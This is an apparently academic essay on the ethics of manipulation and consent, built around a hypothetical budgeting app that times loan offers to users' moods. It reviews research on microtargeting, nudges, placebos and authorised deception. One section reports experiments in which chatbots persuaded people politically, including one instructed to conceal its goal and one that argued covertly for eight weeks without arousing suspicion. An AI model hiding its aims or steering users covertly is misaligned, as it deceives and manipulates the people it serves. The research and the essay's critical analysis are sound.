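The budgeting app exploits an inference about a particular person, which a default doesn't do. Political advertising matched to personality is a closer comparison. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such advertising with people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, a standard personality trait. The researchers used a language model to estimate whether real political advertisements from Facebook in the United Kingdom would each appeal more to open or less open people.

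Every participant rated the persuasiveness of fifteen advertisements on a five-point scale. Five did not match the participant's personality, five did, and five matched but came with a pop-up warning that the participant had to close. In the later two studies, the warning said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The table gives the estimated effects, compared with a matching advertisement that had no warning.

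| Study | Participants | Effect of adding a warning | Effect of not matching personality | Warning effect as a share of the targeting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | −0.026 | −0.215 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | −0.033 | −0.149 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | −0.063 | −0.171 | 37% |

Targeting made the advertisements more persuasive in all three studies, and the warnings removed less than half of that advantage. The warnings' effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and narrowly (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues treated even that effect as negligible because it passed a test of practical equivalence, in which they counted any effect within 0.126 points of zero as too small to matter.

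These bounds are wide relative to the small targeting advantage. A warning that lowered ratings by 0.126 points would have removed 59% of the estimated advantage in Study 1, 85% in Study 2a and 74% in Study 2b, and most people would consider such a warning useful. The experiments give good reason to doubt that pop-ups eliminate the advantage of targeting, but they don't show that pop-ups have no effect. All three estimates were of a small reduction.

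It is also unclear how well the participants' answers measured actual persuasion. They rated how persuasive they found each advertisement, including how much they liked it and wanted to click on it. Carrella and colleagues defend such ratings as a guide to real persuasion, but acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. Someone might rate an advertisement as persuasive because she recognises that it suits her, without having changed her mind about anything. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them.

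Other information about targeting has had a much larger effect. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) showed people an advertisement for a fictitious online bookshop. Some saw no explanation for the advertisement, some read that it was based on products they had clicked on within the survey site, and others read that it was based on products they had clicked on at another website. Interest in the shop averaged 3.87 out of 7 with no explanation and 3.56 with the first explanation, which was not a significant difference, but only 2.83 with the second.

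A second experiment, with an online art gallery, compared information people had stated about themselves with information the company had inferred about them. Interest averaged 2.96 without an explanation, 3.10 with an explanation that the advertisement was based on stated information, and 2.52 with an explanation that it was based on inferences. In both experiments, the explanations that reduced interest revealed practices that a separate group had rated as less acceptable. Other people expected such advertisements to fit their needs about equally well under both kinds of practice, so the drop was probably a reaction to how the company had obtained the information.

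Openness sometimes helped the advertiser. On a website where members of a loyalty programme spend their points, Kim and colleagues changed the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" for some of the 9,079 users. These users clicked on the recommended products slightly more often, looked at them for longer and spent more on them. At a second company, a heading that mentioned what users had shared also increased clicks, though not revenue. Kim and colleagues attributed this to trust in the site, but they didn't vary trust in these field experiments, so other explanations are possible.

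Full disclosure would tell the budgeting app's user that it infers her mood, partly from her phone use outside the app. Going by these findings, many users would then probably lose interest in the loan. A company could avoid some of that reaction by disclosing only its more acceptable practices, which is a reason not to let companies choose what to disclose.

People may be able to learn to spot targeting. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed women ten beauty advertisements, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Participants who had first answered questions about their extraversion and received feedback on their score got 90% right, compared with 64% for a control group. In a second experiment, answering the questions without feedback also raised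 accuracy, to 83%. Reading a description of extraversion did not help; those participants got 72% right, compared with 70% for people who had read about an unrelated trait.

People apparently need to connect the advertiser's strategy with something about themselves, which a general notice rarely helps them do. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether better detection made the advertisements less persuasive. Carrella's pop-ups pointed out the targeting to people and had little effect, so people may recognise targeting and still respond to it.

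### Telling people about AI persuasion

Experiments on AI-written persuasion help show which facts about a message matter to readers, because researchers can keep the message the same and change only what they say about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

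The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling a message as AI-written changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, while only 31% of people without a label thought an AI had written the message. People who saw the label therefore knew the source but didn't give it much weight. This may have been reasonable, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages, and whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

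An AI label does not reveal what the influencer wants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared such a label with fuller disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiment took place shortly before a European Union rule took effect that requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. All participants talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions. These instructions included the position it would defend, its method of persuading with facts and evidence, and an order to conceal its goal.

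Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The label probably failed to weaken the influence because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot.

This comes close to the awareness that Susser and colleagues have in mind, since people learned who was trying to influence them, how and why. The disclosure halved the influence, and it also led participants to argue back more and to judge the conversation more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. The higher rating poses a difficulty for the awareness route, which holds that disclosure should make an influence less manipulative. A defender could answer that participants were condemning the campaign's attempt to hide its aim, which the disclosure had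 just exposed. Even so, many people evidently still call an influence manipulative once they know about it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the instructions as a package, so they couldn't say which part made the difference. They also warned that the effect might fade as people got used to such disclosures. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, whereas outside an experiment they could have refused to talk to it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that people who dislike the prospect of AI persuasion may avoid it, and that experiments that measure opinions only after a conversation will miss this avoidance.

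A more general warning can also weaken an influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

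In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference beyond the general warning. This result doesn't show that Bovens asked for too much in wanting people to know the particular facts. Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation it applied to, so they could easily work out that this chatbot might be trying to persuade them. People don't get that cue from a sentence they accepted in a privacy policy months earlier.

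Concealment may also be less useful to persuaders than it seems. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a study of 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. After four ordinary weeks, some of them spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. This shows that AI persuasion can be powerful without being hidden, but not that openness makes an argument stronger, since the stealthy chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject.

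### Two readings of a null result

When disclosure leaves an influence as strong as before, the reason may be that awareness doesn't protect people. Carrella and colleagues compare their results with research on misinformation, in which people keep relying on a false claim even after accepting a correction. Similarly, an advertisement that suits someone's personality may still appeal to her after she learns why it does.

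Alternatively, the influence may never have depended on concealment. Someone who learns that a default is steering her towards a charitable donation may think the donation is a good idea and keep the default. Her behaviour stays the same because she accepts the influence, so she needs no protection from it.

If people accept an influence, disclosure should weaken it mainly when it reveals something they dislike. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Kim and colleagues found that interest fell when people learned of tracking or inferences they thought unacceptable, but not when the practices were acceptable to them. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which participants imagined choosing features for an apartment. Disclosing the default led them to choose fewer luxury features, but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. Michaelsen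 suspects that the effect of transparency depends largely on whether the nudge fits a person's values and interests.

The same explanation could apply to Carrella's weak warnings. The participants knew that the researchers had matched advertisements to their answers in earlier surveys, so the pop-ups did not expose any secret data collection. People might have reacted differently to a political party that had inferred their personality from their browsing. The pattern has exceptions. In one charity experiment, disclosing a default reduced the share of people who donated part of a small bonus from 62% to 50%, although most people approve of giving to charity.

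Other results suggest that awareness protects people only partly. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment read that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. They thought worse of the campaign but still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some may have been unable to discount what they had heard. Others may have resented the campaign's methods but sensibly accepted a good argument, since the chatbot used facts and evidence. The experiment can't distinguish between these groups because it measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved for good reasons.

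For the same reason, weakening an influence does not always improve people's judgement. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked about equally well across topics and against both factual and emotional appeals, which may mean that people discounted everything the chatbot said, including what was true. They leave the task of making people more discerning, not just more sceptical, to future research.

The awareness route requires that people can decide how much weight to give an influence once it is disclosed. Disclosure doesn't have to weaken the influence, because someone who understands a nudge and welcomes it may reasonably respond as she did before. The difficult case is someone who understands an influence and doesn't want it to affect her, but is affected anyway. If manipulation must be hidden, nobody is manipulating her any longer. But hiding an influence seemed to matter because it denied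 people control, and she still lacks that control.

None of these experiments timed an offer to a moment when someone felt low, so they don't show how often this would happen with the budgeting app. To find out, researchers could ask users, at a calm moment, whether they wanted loan offers when they were feeling down. Later they would send such offers to everyone, with a full explanation on the screen for some users and none for others. If users who had said no borrowed less when they saw the explanation, it would have helped them act on their own view. If they understood the explanation and borrowed just as much, it would not have protected them, even though the company could truthfully say it had hidden nothing.

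## The wrongs of manipulation and which of them consent can remove

Even if an on-screen explanation does not protect a user, the company can still argue that she agreed to the offers. This argument, the permission route, works only if she can permit whatever was wrong with them. Philosophers have argued that manipulation is wrong because it infringes people's rights, undermines their autonomy, uses them or harms them. Consent may remove one of these wrongs and leave another in place.

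Different cases of manipulation may involve different wrongs. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation as such is not wrong even in one respect, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. If he is right, we need to know what is wrong with a particular practice before we can say whether consent excuses it.

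### Cancelled and outweighed wrongs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, an interrogator who manipulates Tonya, a captured terrorist, into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say that he acts rightly. They may think that manipulating her is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, but that the lives he saves outweigh the wrong. In that case he should still prefer a method that doesn't manipulate her, if he has one. Or they may think that her situation cancels the wrong, so he has no moral reason to look for another method. Cancelling seems to describe misdirection in sport better, because misdirection there is acceptable even when no lives are at stake.

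Consent normally removes a wrong. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes home an ornament that its owner has given him. He doesn't have to show that his pleasure in it outweighs the wrong of stealing it, because he hasn't stolen anything. But a surgeon who cured a patient by operating against her will could only argue that the cure outweighed the wrong.

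The budgeting company could defend its loan offers in either way. It could argue that users are better off with the loans, so the benefits outweigh any wrong. It would then still have a reason to look for a better way of offering loans, such as sending the offers at random hours. Or it could argue that users cancelled the wrong by agreeing, in which case it doesn't need to show that the loans did anyone any good. The second defence is stronger, but it covers only what users could and did permit.

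### Rights that a person can waive

Permission is most likely to remove the wrong of manipulation if manipulation wrongs people only by infringing their rights. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference, and that there is no separate right against being manipulated.

Gibert's main evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to wrong him. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the high price of the suits makes him willing to pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing it safe until he takes foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity. Gibert thinks that none of the three people manipulated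 has even a pro tanto complaint, and she points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.

If Gibert is right, consent removes the wrong of manipulation wherever the person can waive the right that the manipulator would otherwise infringe, and some manipulation would not need consent. The company might say that sending truthful loan offers at midnight is no worse than showing someone the suits first. But it also studies a user's phone activity to work out how she feels. If she has a right against this, the company needs her permission, and she doesn't give that permission by agreeing to receive offers.

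In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, Parmer (2024) doubts that these cases support Gibert's conclusion. Arresting a hostage taker and locking him up would violate his rights in other circumstances, yet nobody owes him an apology for that either. The lack of an apology therefore doesn't show that manipulation needs no justification. People disagree about whether sales talk and taunting are acceptable, and even if they are, they may be exempt because of the conventions of competition. That explanation would not help the company much, because someone who opens a budgeting app has not entered a contest with a lender.

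Gibert also has to identify a right that each case of wrongful manipulation infringes. Suppose Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert offers no general theory of these rights. He also doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation. He adds that people often complain simply of being manipulated, and that Gibert must explain why so many of them misdescribe the wrong.

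Massimo Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, arguing that manipulation has a wrong of its own, which lies in how the manipulator uses the other person's reasoning. This disagreement affects what a user would have to permit. Suppose she lets the company read her phone activity and infer her moods, and nobody misleads her. On Gibert's view, the loan offers may not infringe any of her rights. On Renzo's view, she could still complain about how the company uses her, unless she has permitted that too.

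### Autonomy and the last word

In the abstract of her paper, reproduced by Soziopolis, Gibert connects her view with autonomy only because people sometimes call rights against interference "autonomy rights". Many other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomous choice itself. Sarah Buss argued against them in 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues first that manipulation doesn't take away a person's ability to choose, and usually depends on her making a choice. Second, she argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by means that could fairly be called manipulative.

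A defender can reply to the first part that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own aims, which false beliefs and pressure make harder. They can reply to the second part that the manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as in romance, isn't wrongful. This second reply fits the permission route because it suggests that acceptance makes a difference. But a person who would accept something hasn't necessarily agreed to it, and someone who enjoys a partner's flattery may object to the same flattery from a lender.

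Buss's first point seems right about one part of autonomy and wrong about another. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, having the final say over one's own affairs, from non-alienation, living in line with one's own deep commitments. He imagines being on a diet that matters a great deal to him when someone brings out a fancy dessert. If he eats it, he exercises his sovereignty, but his choice doesn't fit his commitments. If his son takes it away despite his protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

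Influence can damage a person's non-alienation even when her consent protects her sovereignty. Suppose a user has resolved never to borrow on impulse. To get an app for free, she knowingly agrees to receive loan offers when she feels low, confident that she will ignore them. The company lets her decide both whether to receive the offers and whether to take a loan. One night she breaks her resolution and borrows. The company has respected her sovereignty, but it has also helped to bring about a choice that she is alienated from, and her earlier consent doesn't change that.

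This does not prove that the company wronged her. People are entitled to risk breaking their own resolutions, and others don't generally have to make sure they keep them. If her agreement was valid, she may have released the company from any duty not to tempt her. But the damage to her autonomy remains, and it is a reason against the practice even if she can no longer complain about it.

Enoch thinks that even a helpful nudge can leave someone less than fully autonomous. He imagines a man who wants to keep kosher but is tempted by bacon, and a cafeteria owner who helps him by placing the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take it, and he acts on his commitments, so he loses neither sovereignty nor non-alienation. But a full explanation of why he keeps kosher has to mention where the owner put the bacon, not only that the choice was his and he made it well. Enoch compares him to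 a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck rather than because of his skill.

Openness reduces the shortfall in autonomy but doesn't remove it. In Enoch's example, a cafeteria posts a sign at the door saying that it places salads at eye level. A customer's decision to go in then helps explain why she ate a salad, though the display still played a part. Enoch can accept this because he thinks autonomy comes in degrees and hardly any choice is fully autonomous. A default that almost nobody opts out of leaves less room for a person's own choice than one that many people opt out of.

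Falling short of full autonomy is not always wrong, even pro tanto, and Enoch says this is true of many transparent nudges that people have consented to. Whether a nudge is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. In his example, someone waits until after a good dinner to bring up a holiday, knowing that his partner will then be more likely to agree to his favourite destination. Partners owe each other some openness to reasons, but they needn't avoid smiling when they ask for something. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small personal relationships, though it still places important limits on them.

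A company that offers to help people budget probably owes them more care about their borrowing than an ordinary lender does, because they have come to it for help managing their money. Consent can change what the company owes them, but a user who agrees to receive offers hasn't obviously agreed that the company may ignore whether those offers undermine her budget.

### Using a person's own judgement

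Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, and many philosophers think that manipulators do this. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Renzo's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, gives the victim's own thinking a larger role. He thinks that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it, so that a person's practical agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

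Parmer (2023) raises a similar worry about nudges in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*. A person may choose the first option that seems good enough, which is often a sensible way to save time. Someone who designs the setting can rely on this and put his preferred option first. She may be reasoning well and still be guiding herself towards his goal. Similarly, a user who needs money may sensibly take the first loan that looks affordable, and the company can make sure its own offer arrives first.

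Agreement can solve this problem by making the manipulator's ends the other person's ends too. It does so in the requested version of the app, where the user wants to save and has asked for help, so the prompts serve her own end. But a user who accepts loan offers in exchange for a free app permits the company to pursue its fees without adopting that end herself, and she may hope never to take out a loan.

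However, sharing ends can't always be necessary. Most employees don't care much about their employer's profits, yet an employer who hires them on fair terms doesn't use them merely as means, because they know what the work is for and have agreed to do it. The loan offers differ because the company profits when the user judges badly, whereas an employer doesn't usually need its staff to be wrong about whether they should work there. Permission to make money from a user therefore doesn't by itself allow a company to take advantage of her judgement when it is weakest.

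If a competent adult understood exactly what a company was doing and why, and agreed to it anyway, it is hard to see how she could later complain that it had used her without her permission. A strict Kantian might still object, since Kant thought that we have duties to respect the humanity in ourselves as well as in others, and it isn't obvious that we can release anyone from those duties, but this objection would not be her personal complaint.

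Renzo extends his account to manipulation meant to benefit the person manipulated. Suppose that Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into staying away. Irving is helping her achieve her own goal, but Renzo thinks that Irving still imposes an end on her, because he has made her success his own end and doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This seems right if Irving acts without asking. If Tonya had asked him to keep her from going back by whatever means worked, she would have chosen the goal and left the means to him, and Renzo's criticism would lose much of its force.

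### Harm and responsibility

Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, since people also object to manipulation that benefits them. But when manipulation harms someone, the harm makes it worse. Consent can't cancel that harm in the way it cancels a duty. If a loan costs a user £200 in interest that she can't afford, she loses that money whether or not she agreed to receive the loan offers.

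Consent can change who has to answer for the harm. A climber who breaks his leg on a route he chose is in as much pain as one who was pushed, but his guide, if she was careful, doesn't owe him what someone who pushed him would owe. Similarly, a user who understood and accepted the risk of late-night offers bears more of the responsibility for her debt, but the debt should still count in judging whether the practice is a good one.

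A second connection between consent and harm concerns information. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. One is Kantian, and the other is that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who lack important information. A real request can correct this by supplying some of that information. For example, a user who asks for savings prompts tells the company which of her choices she regrets. If she only ticks a box, the company learns nothing about what would be good for her. So consent may make harm less likely when it conveys what a person knows about herself, but not merely because she gave it.

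### Consent that a violation brings about

A person may be able to waive a right and still fail to do so. Keith Hyams's *When Consent Doesn't Work* (2011) distinguishes limits on what someone can consent to, such as being unable to consent to torture, from limits that arise from the conditions in which she consents. Philosophers often explain both by saying morality protects people from their own bad decisions. Hyams thinks this explanation works for some cases. It might explain why a little girl can agree to buy a chocolate mouse but not to have surgery.

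It doesn't explain why we care what caused a mistake. We usually hold people to an agreement if their ignorance was their own fault, but not if the other party deliberately kept them ignorant, even though the decision is equally likely to be a bad one in both cases. Hyams explains the difference with two principles: people should not gain from violating someone's rights or threatening to do so, and their victims should not lose by it.

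Consent moves rights from one person to another, so it can produce such gains and losses. If a gunman makes you agree to give him your bicycle, he would gain a right to it and you would lose yours if your consent were treated as effective. Treating it as ineffective means the bicycle is still yours, even while he is riding it. The principles also apply when the victim loses nothing further. If a thief takes a fishing boat that would have stood idle, he must return the boat and give up the fish he catches. On this view, a company that had violated people's rights to get their data could not keep the profits by showing that nobody was poorer.

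A violation can lead someone to consent without making that consent ineffective. Hyams imagines a man who comes home shaken after an attack in the street. His partner comforts him and they have sex, which neither would have wanted that evening had the attack not happened. It would be absurd to say that the attack made their consent ineffective. He suggests that a violation makes consent ineffective only if it makes it involuntary, for instance by leaving the person with no reasonable alternative or by affecting what she believes.

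For the policy version of the app, the important question is which rights people have to information. Hyams describes three common positions without choosing between them:

- People have no right to true information and no right against false information, so false claims undermine consent only if the other party explicitly guaranteed them.
- People have a right against misinformation, which may include misleading truths, but no right that others volunteer anything.
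- People also have a right to relevant information that the other party has or could reasonably obtain.

The user's consent is probably valid on the first position but probably invalid on the third, because the company knew about the timing of its offers and could easily have mentioned it on the sign-up screen. The second position is less clear, but one of Hyams's examples helps. A car salesman who knows that a car has a major fault tells the buyer that there may be a fault, but makes it sound like a routine disclaimer. His statement is true but misleading. Saying that the company "may" time its offers to users' moods, when it does so as a matter of course, is misleading in much the same way.

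### The policy version and the requested version

In the policy version, the user's tick probably removes very little of the wrong. Hyams holds that a person who consents must know what she is consenting to, unless her ignorance is negligent. It seems unfair to call the user negligent for not opening the policy when the company chose to put the relevant sentence where few people would see it. If she has a right that the company not infer her moods, she has not waived it. She also hasn't exercised her sovereignty over whether the company may infer them, or given it permission to exploit her low moments. The company might still argue that its loans do more good than harm, but that argument doesn't depend on her consent.

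If she had instead read the sentence, understood it and ticked the box, she could have waived a right not to have her moods inferred, and the decision to receive the offers would have been hers. Her consent would not have made an unaffordable loan any cheaper or brought an impulsive one into line with her commitments. She could still have objected to how the company used her. The company states in the sentence that it times offers to users' emotional states, but not that it does so because people in low moods accept more loans, so even a careful reader would not have agreed to that.

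Consent removes much more of the wrong in the requested version. The user knows what the app looks for and why, and she chose the purpose herself. She has waived any right against the monitoring that the prompts require, and the prompts help her act on her own commitments. On Enoch's account, her saving is still somewhat less autonomous than if she had managed without help, but she saves partly because of her own request, and the reduced autonomy doesn't wrong her.

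This version is acceptable both because its purpose is better and because her request removes two objections. If the app monitored her moods and sent the same savings prompts without asking, she might save just as much, but the monitoring could infringe her rights, and on Renzo's view the app would be imposing an end on her.

The request does not remove every objection either. If she knowingly asked for loan offers at her worst moments, she could give up the same claims against the company, including the claim that it took advantage of her without permission. The loans could still leave her in debt and at odds with what she cares about. If the company knew this was likely, it would have a reason to refuse, even though she could not say that it wronged her by agreeing.

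## Consent in advance to being deceived or steered

The savings prompts in the requested version of the app work in full view of the user. Other influences stop working once the person notices them. Suppose a user keeps spending down to her last pound, so she asks the app to show her a balance somewhat lower than the real one. If the app also tells her that it is hiding £60 today, she will add the £60 back. She can therefore agree only beforehand and in general terms, not to each false balance as it appears. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can agree to deception at all.

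### The argument that nobody can agree to a lie

Kant's example is a man who borrows money by making a promise he does not intend to keep. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly assent" to this. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, took "cannot" literally. On her reading, the objection to the false promise is that something makes it impossible for the lender to agree, not that he would refuse or be annoyed if he knew.

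Korsgaard imagines that you ask her for a loan, falsely promising to repay it next week. She knows you are lying but gives you the money because she wants you to have it. She still hasn't accepted a false promise, because her knowledge turns the transaction into something else. If she tells you to forget about repaying her, she is giving you a handout. If she keeps quiet, she is only pretending to accept the promise.

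Korsgaard bases a general test on this. A person cannot assent to what you are trying to do if her knowing about it and having the power to stop you would make it impossible. Lying fails the test because a lie deceives only someone who doesn't know that it is a lie. Coercion fails too, since you can't force from someone what she freely gives you. *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* (Kahn, 2014) discusses Onora O'Neill as the other main defender of this reading of Kant. She argued similarly that deception works only while the deceiver's real proposal stays obscure, so its victim can't consent to that proposal.

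If this argument covers all deception, a company whose influence depends on deceiving people can't justify it by getting their permission, however willing they are. But in the loan example, the person knows that a particular statement is false when she hears it. Someone who agrees in advance to be deceived is in a different position, which Korsgaard discusses only in a footnote. Korsgaard accepts that people can agree to remain uninformed. A patient might tell her doctor not to reveal that she is fatally ill, even if she asks. But if she does ask, she can't be certain that the answer is true. Korsgaard also asks whether someone who gives another person general permission to lie to her will then trust that person.

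Whether deception still works on someone who has agreed to it depends on how people respond to a warning, which may vary. A warning can make someone uncertain without making her disbelieve what she is told. A patient who has consented to false reassurance may find some comfort in hearing that she will recover, though she knows the doctor might have said so anyway. Someone who has agreed to let a budgeting app misstate her balance knows that the figure is wrong but not by how much, and she may well spend less as a result. Her consent means something only if she knows what sort of falsehood to expect, and the deception works only if she can't tell exactly what is false. Both conditions can hold if knowing the type of deception doesn't reveal the instance.

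Permission can outlast a person's awareness, as it does when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. This counts against a reply that a defender of Korsgaard might make, that the user must be able to consent while the deception is happening. Unlike surgery, deception depends on the person's ignorance, so people have to agree to it earlier and less specifically than they agree to most other things. But this doesn't show that their agreement lapses when the deception begins.

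### Knowing the type but not the instance

People who buy tickets to a magic show know that the magician will mislead them about how the tricks work. They don't know which gesture is meant to distract them, and they would enjoy the show less if they did. They have given the magician permission to make them believe that a coin is in his left hand, but not to use the same sleight of hand to steal their watches and keep them.

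Poker is similar, though the players are trying to beat each other. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that people have a right not to be deceived, which they can waive in one domain while keeping it in others. Poker players waive it, at least implicitly, for the cards they hold, so bluffing isn't dishonest. Hiding an extra card in a sleeve is dishonest, because the other players never agreed to be deceived about that.

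Surprise parties are a weak example of advance consent, because friends who lie to arrange one have rarely asked permission. Critics of Kant cite these parties as harmless deception that his principles would wrongly forbid. According to Kahn, O'Neill can reply that only a person's fundamental principles need to be ones that others could consent to. O'Neill wrote that the jokes and surprises through which people express friendship "do not count as deceptions". Kahn admits that some readers will find this sophistical, because it makes them wonder when a deception really counts as one.

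Whether or not O'Neill is right, she doesn't claim in her reply that the guest of honour has consented. A guest who once said she would love a surprise party has given something close to permission for one, but if she has always said she hates them, her friends have no permission, whatever they think of her reasons. Most hosts are somewhere in between and guess what their friend would like. A company that says its users wouldn't mind is also guessing, but it doesn't know them as friends do.

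The hardest case is a smoker who asks his friends to trick him out of smoking. They might tell him that the shop has closed or that they have no cigarettes left. He knows who will deceive him and why, but not when. His friends can do what he asked only by saying things he may believe, so it would be odd for him to complain afterwards that the shop had been open. But suppose they tell him that his doctor has rung with bad news about his lungs. This is also a trick to stop him smoking, and it might work better than the others, but he could reasonably say that he never agreed to anything like it. A description such as "tricks to stop me smoking" can accurately cover things that would horrify the person who agreed to it.

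### Authorised deception

Researchers have tried to turn this sort of agreement into a formal procedure, particularly in studies of the placebo effect. A placebo is an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, and part of its effect on pain comes from what patients expect. To separate the effect of expectation from a drug's chemical effect, researchers sometimes use a "balanced placebo design" with four groups. They tell two groups that they are getting the drug and two that they are getting a placebo, but one group in each pair receives the opposite.

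Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, described related experiments on patients. In one, thirteen women with irritable bowel syndrome underwent painful pressure from a balloon. The researchers said they were testing four drugs but gave the women two forms of one drug and two placebos. The women's usual gastroenterologist carried out the study. In another, patients with asthma inhaled salt water that researchers described as a drug that would either open or narrow their airways. The researchers reported that all the patients had given informed consent, which Miller and colleagues found puzzling.

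Researchers usually deal with deception by debriefing participants, which means telling them the truth afterwards. Miller and colleagues thought this inadequate. They compared it to compensation for an injury, which doesn't cancel the infringement of the victim's rights. Um points out that after a debriefing, participants can understand, forgive or tolerate what happened, and may be able to withdraw their data, but they can no longer decide not to take part.

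In authorised deception, researchers warn people at the start that the study involves deception. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, called this "second order consent", because people agree to the use of deception without learning what it is. In the consent form that Miller and colleagues proposed, researchers state that they have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and need to do so to get valid results. They add that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that they will explain the deception at the end. Miller and colleagues don't call this fully informed consent, but they consider it compatible with the spirit of informed consent because people can refuse to take part in deceptive research.

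One worry is that nobody would enrol if warned about the deception. Miller and colleagues replied that if the warning put people off, this would show that they didn't want researchers to deceive them, which would cast doubt on hiding the deception. This seems right, and a company that fears its users would refuse likewise has a reason to ask them.

The other worry, which Korsgaard raises as a question about trust, is that people who know a study involves deception may become suspicious and behave differently. Two early experiments suggested otherwise. Holmes and Bennett led students to expect painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had heard that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others, by their own reports and by their pulse and breathing. Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial, with true or false information about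 the verdict. Warning half of them that they might be "purposefully misinformed" did not change how they assigned responsibility. But psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone warns them.

### A test with a fake painkiller

Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process...*, tested the procedure on the placebo effect. They recruited 40 adults with an average age of about 22 through flyers on a university campus, and randomly assigned 20 to authorised deception and 20 to ordinary deception. They told everyone that the study was about a new painkilling cream called Alevocaine. The authorised group's consent form also contained the paragraph Miller and colleagues had proposed, and the experimenter read it aloud to make sure nobody missed it.

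The experiment took place in a room made to look like a doctor's office. Participants first rated the pain from a series of heat pulses on a 0-to-10 scale, and the researchers worked out which temperatures each person would rate as a 3 and a 6. They then applied the same moisturiser to two patches of the person's forearm, calling it Alevocaine on one patch and a control cream on the other. During the training trials, they secretly used the lower temperature on the Alevocaine patch so that the cream seemed to work. In the final trial, they used the higher temperature on both patches. If people still reported less pain under Alevocaine, the difference was a placebo effect.

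The effect averaged 1.05 points in the authorised group (standard deviation 1.43) and 1.40 in the other group (standard deviation 2.35). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Nine people in the authorised group had wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug, compared with seven in the other group.

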